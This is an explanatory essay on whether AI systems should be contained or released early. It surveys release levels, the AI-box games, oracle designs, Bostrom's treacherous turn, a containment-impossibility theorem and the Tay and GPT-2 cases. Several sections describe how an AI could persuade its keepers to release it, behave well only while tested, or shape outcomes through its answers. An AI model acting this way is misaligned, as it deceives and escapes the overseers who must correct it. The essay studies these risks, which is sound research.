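# Containing AI systems or releasing them early: which is the safer strategy?

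## What "the box" and open release mean

A company that has trained a new, stronger AI model must decide what the model may access and who may use it. It can run the model on machines with no outside connection and let a few staff question it, or it can post the model on the internet for anyone to copy. Writers on AI safety call the first arrangement "the box". The more exact term is containment, which means limiting what an AI system can learn from, connect to or affect so that a fault in it cannot cause widespread harm. Older texts use the terms "boxing" or "confinement" for the same thing.

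Few real decisions amount to complete containment or fully open release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy", and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that only the developer can access to systems that anyone can download in full. Solaiman based this scale on how developers announced and released their systems between 2018 and 2022, so it begins with a finished model. Some of the most important choices come earlier, during training, so a full scale has to start there.

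### From training data to downloadable weights

One mild form of containment is to leave some text out of a language model's training data. OpenAI, for example, filters out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that collect personal information. A developer worried about biological weapons could also filter out certain virology papers. A model cannot simply repeat what it never read, though it may be able to work some of it out. If the filter misses something, the surest remedy is to train the model again, which is slow.

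The next choice is whether the model may use a network while it trains. Much of modern training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A model that will later do research for people needs material to practise on, and the open web is the obvious source. The alternative is a sandbox, a computing environment meant to stop a program from reaching anything outside it. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now practise on a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. A developer can cut a live connection at any moment, but that won't recall a message the model has already sent or restore other people's files that it has deleted.

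Once a model works, the developer's own staff usually get it first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system is no longer an experiment and does real work there. The paper's examples include Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which the company can set up to work on its own private code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code.

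A model at this step is hidden from the public but hardly contained. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. Kwon and Casper add that an internal system may read private code, write to experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. A customer's chatbot can do none of this on the company's machines. So a model that the public has never seen may have wider access than one that millions of people use, and a single scale from closed to open hides this difference. Kwon and Casper rely partly on public statements by company heads, which establish that such uses exist but not how common they are. Internal access will matter more if *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is right that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. A company can switch off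 an internal model at any time, but the code that the model wrote stays in use, and any influence it had on the design of its successor remains.

In a limited release, the developer gives the system to selected outsiders. For example, vetted security teams might get early access to a model that is very good at finding holes in software, so that they can repair the holes before attackers find them. People who accept this idea still disagree about how many teams should have access. In its action plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and limiting such abilities to a small number of chosen organisations. The developer can end a limited release as long as the model stays on its own servers, but it loses that control if it gives users the weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. Solaiman points out that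 users can share a screen or a password, or send the files to a friend, and considers gates on downloads unreliable as a technical mechanism but still a barrier worth having.

Solaiman counts staged release as its own level, but it is perhaps better seen as a way of moving along the scale. The developer releases one system in steps, by size, features or number of users, and can stop between them. The pauses give the developer time to watch for malicious users and study possible harms. Solaiman estimates that substantial research of this kind takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so a developer is unlikely to learn much from a pause of a few days.

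Most people use AI one step further on, through a company's servers, as with ChatGPT. The public types into a website, or other firms' programs send requests through an interface (an API), and the weights never leave the developer's computers. The developer can therefore log what people ask, cap the number of requests, close an account, repair the model for everybody at once, or turn it off. Shevlane calls such arrangements structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that they all leave decisions about access with the developer, who controls the interface. It proposes sorting users into tiers by purpose and putting regulators in charge of the tiers. Hosting also limits outside researchers, who can question the model but cannot study its inner workings.

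The next step on the scale is downloadable weights, as with the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. Such models are usually called *open-weight*, because their developers often withhold the training data and code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls every release from this step onward irreversible. The same asymmetry is central to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026): a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall them after that. Once the weights are out, the developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what, and users can train away its refusals. If someone finds a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the correction reaches only those who choose to install it. A website that hosts the files can delete them, which will deter casual users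 but not determined ones who already have a copy or know someone who does.

This may be a case against open weights for some models. But Tse and colleagues also note that the largest models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and modify, which mostly limits the worst misuse of them to well-resourced groups. They also list many benefits. Independent researchers can check a developer's claims against the model itself, a hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, and security teams can adapt a model to their own systems without waiting for a supplier. How to weigh these benefits against the risks is unsettled. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) surveyed practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

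Withdrawing a model may also not undo the harm it has done. Irreversible harm is damage that no one can undo by withdrawing or repairing the system. If a hosted model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, the company can turn the model off within the hour, but the pathogen will still exist. No one can recall an open-weight model, but that hardly matters if its worst fault is inventing book titles. The ability to withdraw a release is most useful when harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice and act.

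### Misuse, misalignment and social disruption

The usefulness of a restriction depends on the danger. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sorts possible failures into three kinds, and most of the later dispute fits these categories. Misuse means people using a system to do harm. Misalignment means a system pursuing something other than what its developers or users intend. Social disruption means damage from rapid change, such as growing inequality or tension between groups, which can happen even when every user is honest and every system works as intended.

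The model that finds holes in software can illustrate all three kinds of risk. If a criminal uses it to break into a bank, that is misuse, and the model may be working perfectly. If an honest engineer asks it to test one network and it breaks into another because that helps it finish the job, that is misalignment. If it finds flaws faster than small firms can fix them, so that only large companies can afford to stay safe online, society has a problem that no one in particular caused.

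Giving the model only to vetted security teams mostly prevents criminal misuse. It does little about misalignment, since a misaligned system could still do damage when a vetted engineer with wide permissions uses it. Training the model offline keeps its errors during training away from other people's computers, but doesn't affect what a criminal does with the finished model. Filtering the training data can make a model less useful to a would-be poisoner even after the weights are public, but a model that knows no toxicology can still ignore its instructions.

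Keeping a model from the public altogether has the most uneven effects, though it looks like the safest course. Strangers cannot misuse the model, but insiders can. OpenAI's examples of misuse include censorship and surveillance, which institutions carry out more often than lone criminals do. Inside the company, the model may also run with fewer safeguards and more permissions than any public product, so the danger from misalignment remains and could even grow. The effect on society is harder to predict. Withholding the model gives people more time to prepare, but if nobody outside knows what is coming, that time may go unused and the change may arrive all at once. Solaiman adds that withholding leaves the power that the technology brings with a few rich organisations.

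Tse and colleagues provide some evidence that the dangers can be separated in this way. Their framework leaves out two classes of risk, loss of control over AI systems and harm to society at large, because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make either worse than ordinary commercial release does. If they are right, a ban on downloads would protect mainly against misuse. But open release is a young practice, so a lack of evidence is not strong evidence of safety, and they say they will add both risks if the evidence changes. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, also publishes open models. The separation is also imperfect, since the framework's list of accidents includes cases in which users retrain an open model on harmless data and unintentionally weaken its safeguards.

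### The question that divides the two strategies

The case for containment is that some mistakes cannot be undone. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its developers should not release it until they have good reason to trust it, and they should gather that evidence where a failure would only ruin an experiment. Needless caution delays the benefits by some months, whereas a premature release may do permanent harm.

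The opposing strategy, iterative deployment, is to release a series of gradually stronger systems to the public and use the lessons from each to make the next one safer. (Staged release, by contrast, concerns a single system.) OpenAI argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because millions of people will use a system in ways that no tester imagined, so theory and laboratory tests cannot reveal every problem in advance. On this view, it is better to find the faults while systems are weak and mistakes do less harm, and to let schools, courts and employers get used to the technology gradually. A company that keeps everything in the laboratory until the system is very powerful gets none of this practice.

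Both arguments are good if their assumptions about how failures arrive are right. The crux is whether the worst failures will first appear in a small form that people can survive and repair. Iterative deployment depends on this, because dealing with the small failures then prepares developers for the large ones. The argument for containment gets its force from the possibility that the worst failures won't appear in that form first.

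Which strategy is safer depends partly on whether AI improves in small steps or sudden jumps, and OpenAI bases its strategy on the assumption of small steps. Smooth progress would not quite settle the question, though, because harm could still come suddenly. A dishonest clerk might handle petty cash without error for ten years, then steal once given the keys to the safe. A misaligned system might likewise cause no trouble while people could easily catch and correct it, and every early release would then wrongly reassure its developers.

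Containment has a similar weakness. Its advocates want to test that a system is safe before releasing it, but a model may recognise or suspect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This makes the results harder to trust, because the model may behave well for reasons that do not apply outside the test. Containing the model for longer does not solve this problem if it can tell that it is contained.

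The two camps are closer in practice than their slogans make them sound. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits. If so, it would probably test the model in secure settings. It might then limit access to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed but not the model itself. These are all forms of containment. Few people who favour containment want to keep a useful system contained permanently.

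The answer to the crux may also depend on the danger. Fraud comes in all sizes, so a developer can learn from many small frauds before anyone attempts a huge one. An engineered pandemic has no obvious small version, and the first case could be the worst. Misalignment is hard to classify because people disagree about whether the minor disobedience of today's models is an early form of what they fear or something different.

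## The argument for containment and its early critics, 1993 to 2021

The argument for containing AI systems predates any system that needed containment. By the early 1990s, a few engineers and science-fiction writers expected machines to overtake human intelligence within decades, and they wondered how anyone could use such a machine without knowing whether it was hostile. One proposal was to test the machine where its errors could not spread and to take only answers from it.

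The argument for containment is better than its critics sometimes allow. A developer can't tell a new system's aims from its code, so somebody has to watch the system act, preferably where a failure does no lasting harm. People mostly want knowledge from a machine cleverer than themselves, such as a cure or the design of a better engine. The machine can stay contained while that knowledge is passed out, so containment seems to give up very little.

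In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) credits a version of this proposal to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and would be a threat, but thought that people could confine them with rules or physical barriers and then examine and use their results safely. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He compared the machine to a person locked in a house, with limited communication to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, a master who spends one minute reading a message gives the prisoner almost two years to plan the next one.

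The person confined to the house in the thought experiment, though, already wants to leave and understands other people. Speed alone would not give a machine that wish or that understanding. Vinge partly concedes this when he doubts that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. His argument therefore applies to machines that can model their keepers about as well as a human prisoner could, and has little bearing on weaker ones.

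Vinge also had an objection that does not depend on the prisoner comparison. He argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine. He was writing about rules built into the machine's mind, but the objection applies at least as well to a box, because a company that tightly limits what its system can do will worry about rivals that set no limits.

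### What a perfect seal would cost

In the ideal form of containment, excellent engineers with unlimited money build an AI system inside a simulated world with no exit, watch how it behaves, and decide later whether to let it into ours. By 2010 this ideal was known in the philosophical literature as the "leakproof singularity", and there was already a short argument that it could not be achieved.

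An AI system cannot be both useful and perfectly contained. To use it, people must at least observe it, and whatever they observe is information that has left the box. People act on information, so events inside the box affect events outside it through human decisions. Only a system that nobody ever observes has no such influence, and that system is useless and also untested, since testing requires observation.

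The system's influence on its keepers matters because they decide whether to release it. In most versions of the plan, they intend to do so eventually if they like what they see, so the system only needs to affect what they see and can get out without finding a technical flaw. To prevent this, the keepers would also have to stop information about people from reaching the system, because a system that knows nothing about people can hardly tailor its behaviour to them. This is very difficult, since even the design of a simulated world contains hints about its designers. It is impossible with a language model, which learns from an enormous amount of human writing.

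The philosophers who made this argument still saw some value in containment. They thought a far superhuman system would almost certainly get out if it had reason to, but that people might be able to observe early systems for a time while keeping control, and that a system in a virtual world was safer to study than one with a robot body. They also noted that if the contained systems were conscious, switching them off might be a grave wrong, and it would be better to slow them down while deciding what to do.

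### The AI-box games

Many people doubted that an AI could persuade a gatekeeper to release it, since a gatekeeper determined to keep it contained could simply keep saying no. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, heard this objection repeatedly and replied that a mind well above the human level would make the gatekeeper want to say yes. In 2002 he offered to act out the dispute in a private text chat of at least two hours, with himself as the AI and a sceptic as the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper did not let the AI out, Yudkowsky would pay $10.

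After two games, Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may resist by any means, including stubbornness. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to release it, so tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that onlookers could not read the transcript and assure themselves that they would have held out.

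He won the first game, in March 2002 against Nathan Russell, and the second, in July against David McFadzean, for a stake of $20. Others then offered him thousands of dollars to play against them. He played three more games, won one and lost two, and then stopped, having been released in three of five games. LessWrong's *AI Boxing* also reports 26 games by Justin Corwin, who won many but not all of them; no exact count of his wins seems to survive. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, a later player, Tuxedage, reports one win followed by two losses. Tuxedage played the last two games partly to learn whether the win had been luck.

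This evidence is thin, and Yudkowsky himself calls it "strictly anecdotal". Even if the players had been a fair sample of gatekeepers, five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not a fair sample, because Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who favoured boxing and could not imagine being persuaded, whereas Corwin approached his own subjects. The players' word is the only record of what happened. The stakes were also tiny compared with the imagined ones, and a gatekeeper with $10 to gain may have cared less than a real one would. Yudkowsky's two losses came after the money had grown, which fits that explanation.

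The rules also distort the result. One gatekeeper decides alone and may not consult friends or a committee. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player may claim to have provided one, and the game treats the cure as real. A laboratory would not have to accept these conditions. But the AI player was only a human typing for an evening, so the games could also understate the danger from a much more capable AI.

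An online essay, *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, argues that if Yudkowsky can talk himself out of an imaginary box half the time, he should be able to talk himself out of prison, yet guards very rarely let prisoners go, even prisoners cleverer than they are. Most people probably share this objection. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks clever talk always works. It is a weaker defence of containment, because a guard's job does not involve taking the prisoner's advice, whereas a laboratory that boxes an AI wants to use its output, so the staff are supposed to listen to it.

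Rare failures can also defeat containment. If each conversation carried an independent 1% chance of release, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, over 100 conversations and more than 99% over 500. A keeper who is right to say "I would almost certainly refuse" may still be a poor safeguard when a company has many keepers and the conversations continue indefinitely. Nobody knows the real rate, and it can't be estimated from the games, though they make it hard to insist that it is zero.

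### Oracles and the price of an answer

If open conversation is the weak point, the obvious remedy is to restrict it. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an Oracle AI, a system that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The approach looks attractive because almost any AI can become an oracle if its makers limit its contact with the world enough. They thought an oracle might be safer than other designs but still found considerable problems with it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still cites them for the view that isolating an oracle offers little guarantee of safety if its aims conflict with those of its users.

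Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even if a perfect box blocked every other way for an AI to affect the world, the AI could still affect it through its answers.

An oracle's forecast can change the result it predicts, even if the oracle isn't hostile. Armstrong and O'Rourke invented 26 companies whose profits would range from 0 to 25 if nobody published a forecast. When investors and customers saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict the profits, using only the rounds in which its forecast stayed hidden. Its error fell to zero in those rounds but persisted in the public ones, because the forecast itself had changed the result. For example, a company that would have earned 6 received a forecast of 6 and earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

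One possible repair is to reward the oracle for forecasts that prove accurate after publication, but such forecasts can still change the outcome. The oracle would look for a forecast x that comes true once people have heard it, which means solving x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x. The solution is 10.5, and the company then earns 10.5 instead of the 6 it would have earned without a published forecast. The reward for accuracy is enough to make the oracle raise profits by 75%, even though nobody asked it to and it has no goal of doing so. In a more complicated economy, several different forecasts might each come true if published, and the oracle would in effect choose the outcome by choosing which one to publish. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions of this type, where the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

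They also considered restricting the system's answers. Its keepers would draw up a list in advance, remove anything that might be dangerous, and allow the system only to pick an item from the list. A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If the list has n answers, each reply carries at most log₂ n bits, and less if some answers are more likely than others. A yes-or-no oracle therefore reveals at most one bit per reply, and a system with 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible answers reveals at most ten.

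By comparison, a message of 100 characters, using only letters and spaces, is one of about 10^143 possible messages and can carry around 475 bits, which is enough for an argument, a lie or a recipe. A single bit is too short to contain an argument, so it is hard to see how the word "yes" could persuade anyone to release the system.

The vetting this kind of safety requires grows quickly, because every extra bit doubles the list of answers that somebody has to check. Going from 2 answers to 1,024 makes the oracle ten times as informative and the vetting 512 times as long. At a minute per answer, a list of 1,024 takes about 17 hours to check, which is tedious but possible. A list long enough for 30 bits, which is still less information than a short sentence holds, has over a billion entries and would take one person some 2,000 years.

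The loss of usefulness is just as plain. Ten bits will pick out the most promising of 1,024 candidate drugs. They will not explain the choice, or describe a drug that the chemists had not thought of, which is the sort of thing people wanted a superhuman adviser for. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, accept that a few multiple-choice questions would stop a system from talking its way out, but object that it would then be far less useful and much harder to develop and study. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work.)

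The limit also applies to each reply separately, not to the whole series. Ten yes-or-no answers can form any of 1,024 sequences, so together they can carry as much information as one answer from a list of 1,024. In general, q replies, each chosen from n options, can carry q × log₂ n bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the system gain nothing from any reply except the present one. They give the example of keepers who trust messages of up to five bits, or 32 possibilities, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. The keepers could ask for each half of the answer separately. Both halves would come from a list of 32 harmless items, but nobody would have checked the 1,024 ways of combining them. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise splitting a question only when the keepers can verify each part before asking for the next.

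However, bits measure how much the system can choose, and a small choice can have large effects. If a million patients are waiting for a new drug and the system is asked whether it is safe, a false one-bit "yes" could harm many of them. A narrow channel makes it hard for the system to manipulate its keepers with words, but it doesn't protect people who believe a wrong answer.

So the keepers need a way to judge advice that they could not have produced. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes studying this problem with chess. A player receives moves from a much stronger adviser, which may be trying to help or trying to make the player lose. The chance of sabotage is high enough that always ignoring the adviser is better than always obeying, so any benefit must come from the player's skill at telling good advice from bad. A friendly adviser may therefore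 do best to suggest only moves whose merit the player can understand, in which case the safest advice would be the advice that goes least beyond the player's own thinking. The paper describes the oracle approach as "only moderately promising" and likely to work for a short time at best, but argues that the stakes justify the research.

### Good behaviour as a pretence

Even if the keepers resist every argument and no answer does any harm, they must eventually decide whether to release the system. The obvious evidence is how it has behaved in containment. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this evidence is unreliable, because a misaligned system has a reason to behave well while its keepers can still correct it or turn it off, but not afterwards. He called the resulting change in behaviour the "treacherous turn".

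The argument assumes that the system has aims beyond the test, understands that its treatment depends on the result, and knows what a well-meaning system would do. If so, a friendly system and a treacherous one will produce identical test records. Babcock and colleagues make the same point from an engineering perspective, writing that systems that know they are being tested will probably try to pass, "even if they're being tested for a property they lack". Developers now see part of this, awareness of being evaluated, in their own models.

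Suppose that of 100 boxed systems, 80 are benign, 10 are hostile and clumsy, and 10 are hostile and careful. Before testing, a system chosen at random has a 20% chance of being hostile. The test catches the clumsy ones and passes the other 90, of which 10 are hostile, so the risk falls to about 11%. Repeating the same test, even a thousand times, doesn't reduce the risk further, because the remaining hostile systems can all pass it. A developer who counts a thousand clean results as a thousand pieces of evidence will be far too confident that the systems are safe.

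Bostrom also described how a long public record could mislead people in the same way. He imagined decades in which AI systems drive vehicles and run machinery, and nearly all their accidents come from a lack of intelligence. Each smarter model causes fewer accidents, so the public concludes that smarter systems are safer. This is true until a system is smart enough to behave well for strategic reasons, and the record would not show when that happened.

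The weakest part of the argument is probably the timing. Systems improve by degrees, and one might expect a system to begin to deceive before it can deceive well. If that interval exists and lasts long enough, frequent testing during development would catch clumsy lies that a single examination at the end would miss. This helps only if the developers treat such a lie as a warning. If they merely train the system until they no longer catch it lying, they may have taught it to deceive more carefully. Only real systems could show whether there will be such an interval, and in 2014 none existed that could settle the question.

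Bostrom concluded that boxing alone was not enough. He divided ways of controlling a superhuman system into capability control, which limits what it can do and includes boxing, and motivation selection, which tries to give it aims that people can live with. He recommended capability control mainly as a supplement to motivation selection. On this view, boxing can give people time, which they must use to get the system's aims right.

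### The theorem that containment is uncomputable

All these objections leave open the possibility that a program could act as the gatekeeper, inspecting an AI before it runs, predicting what it would do, and blocking it if the result would be harmful. Such a program could not be flattered or bored. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, set out to prove that no program can do this job. The article circulated as a preprint for five years before a journal published a version in 2021.

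"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" (2021) begins by assuming, in containment's favor, that harm to humans has been precisely defined. Let R be the program that controls the AI, and let D be its input, which for an AI acting in the world is the state of the world. The *harming problem* is to compute a function Harm(R, D) that returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. The function must always finish and be right for every possible R and D. A gatekeeper could then run any program for which Harm returns FALSE and block the rest.

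The proof relies on a 1936 result of Alan Turing's about the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program T, started on a given input I, will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose there were such a program, called Halt. A second program could then take the text of any program and use Halt to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. The second program would run for ever if Halt's answer was "stops", and stop if the answer was "runs for ever". If the second program were given its own text, either answer from Halt would be wrong, so Halt cannot exist.

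Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect harm checker would give us Halt after all:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and afterwards, if that ever finishes, carries out an action that harms humans.
3. Running T on I harms nobody in itself, because it is a pure calculation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if T stops on I, and otherwise never gets that far.
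4. Submit HaltHarm to the checker. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) returns TRUE exactly when T stops on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, the checker has solved the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no such checker.

To apply this to AI, the researchers assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, receive any input, and take at least one harmful action. They add that a more general result, Rice's theorem, limits our ability to answer nearly every interesting question about what programs do. Roughly, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. We might not even be able to tell in general whether a machine is superintelligent.

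The proof is correct, but it is so general that we should be careful about what follows from it. None of its five steps depends on intelligence. If we replace the harmful action with deleting a user's photographs, the same reasoning shows that no checker can decide, for every program, whether it will delete them. People still install software, and they rarely regret it. Alfonseca and colleagues recognize this. They point out that nobody can prove in general that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, yet we are confident that it won't. They doubt that such practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, and they may be right, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

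The theorem rules out a single checker that works for every program, but it leaves open what we can prove about a particular one. We can be certain, for example, that a program that prints a greeting and stops will stop. The researchers' own example of a difficult case also illustrates this. A "busy beaver" is a tiny program that writes as many symbols as it can before stopping, and no general method can identify all of them. When the preprint appeared, the best known example with five working states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 rival machines had resisted all attempts to show that they ran for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case, using different arguments for different kinds of machine and a computer to check the proof, although the general problem remains unsolvable.

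A gatekeeper could also approve a program only when it finds a proof that the program is harmless, and block everything else, including programs it cannot decide about. The theorem does not rule out this gatekeeper, which never approves a harmful program. But it will block some harmless programs, perhaps nearly all the useful ones. A gatekeeper that blocked everything would need no computation, and would amount to the developers deciding not to run the system. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude such solutions by definition, since they call a machine "containable" only if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to expect harm *and* allows it to act otherwise. The impossibility comes from requiring both conditions for every program, without error.

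The theorem also has little bearing on a machine that runs for a limited time. To find out whether a program stops within a billion steps, anyone can run it for a billion steps. Whether an AI would do harm within a week is also a bounded question in principle, but answering it by simulation would require a copy of the relevant part of the world, including the people in it. That is hopeless in practice because the world is complicated and harm is hard to define, and neither problem has much to do with Turing's argument.

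The researchers anticipate the objection that particular programs can be proved safe. Engineers mathematically verify only restricted kinds of software, they write, such as programs for scheduling trains. A machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the world and could not work under those restrictions. This is their most serious argument, and like Vinge's point about competition, it concerns what developers must give up for safety. It might persuade a developer that no proof will be ready in time, but the developer would still have to choose between not running the system and running it behind a barrier that nobody has proved sound.

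### The case for an imperfect box

Most of these critics had in mind a perfect box around a vastly superhuman machine. In the same year as the theorem, Babcock and colleagues asked whether less burdensome measures, with known gaps, could still make the development of AGI less dangerous. They thought the existing containment proposals were too burdensome for any project with competitors.

They argue that they could, because of how such a system is likely to arrive. It will probably be a buggy experiment, and its makers may have designed it for something narrower than general intelligence, then found it far more capable than they expected. Nobody builds elaborate containment for an experiment that looks routine, so the system will run under whatever precautions are already standard in the laboratory. A precaution that is easy enough to become standard can prevent more accidents than a much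 better one that few laboratories adopt. Suppose an excellent barrier would stop 99% of accidents but only one laboratory in twenty would adopt it, while a mediocre barrier would stop 60% and four in five would adopt it. If the laboratories are equally accident-prone, the excellent barrier would prevent about 5% of all accidents and the mediocre one 48%. These numbers are made up, but only quite extreme ones would reverse the result.

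Babcock and colleagues classify containment measures by how much they burden the developer. *Light* measures take about as much trouble as adopting a new software library, *medium* ones noticeably slow the work or weaken the system, and *heavy* ones, such as limiting the system to a short list of fixed answers, severely restrict what anyone can do with it. They thought that research in 2016 needed only light measures and that stricter ones were unlikely to be adopted. They did not expect light measures to be enough for a system that had shown it could improve itself.

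An imperfect barrier is also more useful against accidents than against deliberate escape attempts, and many of the early dangers may be accidents. Babcock and colleagues describe a system that learns to play a video game for the highest possible score. The system has no reason to distinguish the game's rules from its bugs, so it will use a bug as readily as a ladder if that earns more points. If the software around the game also has faults, the pursuit of points might take the system somewhere its developers never intended, even though it isn't trying to escape. A modest barrier may well stop it, and if the barrier also alerts the developers, they learn something about their system that its score would not have shown.

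Testing is the main way to find out how capable a system is and what it is inclined to do, but the three researchers point out that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves". Developers therefore need some containment before they know whether a system requires it. This is an argument for starting to build containment early, while the systems are weak. Engineers trust software with critical tasks only after years of use and inspection, and a barrier started early will have lost many of its faults by the time a fault would be serious.

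The main objection is that an imperfect container may encourage people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. A team that would never run a suspicious system on an open network might run it in a container they wrongly believe is secure. The danger is greatest if the container holds every weak system for ten years, so that everybody comes to trust it, and then fails to hold the first strong one. Babcock and colleagues partly accept this objection. They want a container to hold even when the system inside is significantly more intelligent than anyone anticipated, and they admit that no software available to them met their requirements.

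By 2018, the idea that boxing suits weaker systems had appeared in surveys of the field. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) write that keeping a highly intelligent system in its box may be infeasible, but that boxing may still be a useful way to constrain more limited systems. A developer who accepts this needs to know whether a system is limited enough to box, and has to find out mostly from tests that a capable enough system could deliberately fail.

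## The first decisions to release or hold back, 2016 to 2022

Between 2016 and 2022, while writers on AI safety were still debating hypothetical systems, companies began to decide whether to release real ones or hold them back. Nearly all of these systems only produced text, and none came close to being able to plan an escape, so they are poor evidence on whether containment would work on a hostile system. They are better evidence on how well developers can predict the effects of either choice.

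### Tay on Twitter

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. The company had some reason for confidence, because its earlier chatbot, XiaoIce, already had about 40 million users in China. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), its staff had also built in filters, run user studies with varied groups, and stress-tested Tay under a range of conditions. They then wanted a much larger group of users, expecting to learn more from them and improve Tay.

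Within a day, a group of users had organised an attack, sending Tay offensive phrases. Tay based its replies on its exchanges with users, and it began to post racist messages of its own. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours, according to MIT Technology Review (quoted in Hasnain, 2022). The company apologised and admitted a "critical oversight" but did not describe the flaw that the attackers had exploited.

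Microsoft's conclusion was close to what OpenAI would later call iterative deployment. It wrote that developers cannot fully predict how people will misuse a system "without learning from mistakes", and so have to improve it step by step, often in public. Tay supports this only in part. Microsoft had designed its stress tests to make talking to Tay a pleasant experience, and people testing for that will rarely try to make a chatbot praise a dictator. A dozen testers instructed to do so might have found the fault in private. Tay is good evidence that strangers will do things that friendly testers don't, but weaker evidence that only a public release could have revealed the problem.

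XiaoIce's record also did not prepare Microsoft for Twitter. XiaoIce had been tested very widely, by forty million users, but they were different users on different websites.

The harm was ugly but small, and withdrawal mostly worked, though a system that its makers had decided to contain could still reach the public by mistake. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter a week later while testing it, and the chatbot posted about drugs before the company shut it down again.

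### GPT-2 and the first staged release

Three years later OpenAI took the opposite approach and considered the risks before release. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The model could continue a text coherently for a page or more. On familiar subjects about half its attempts were reasonable, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts, and spam. The company therefore released a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

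OpenAI said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and it knew that other groups could build the same thing. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction among academics who worked on language. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had held it back mainly to attract attention.

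In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months. By May it planned to release the models from smallest to largest and let selected partners study the largest ones in the meantime. It released the version with 124 million parameters in February, the one with 355 million in May, the one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what the company and its partners did during those nine months.

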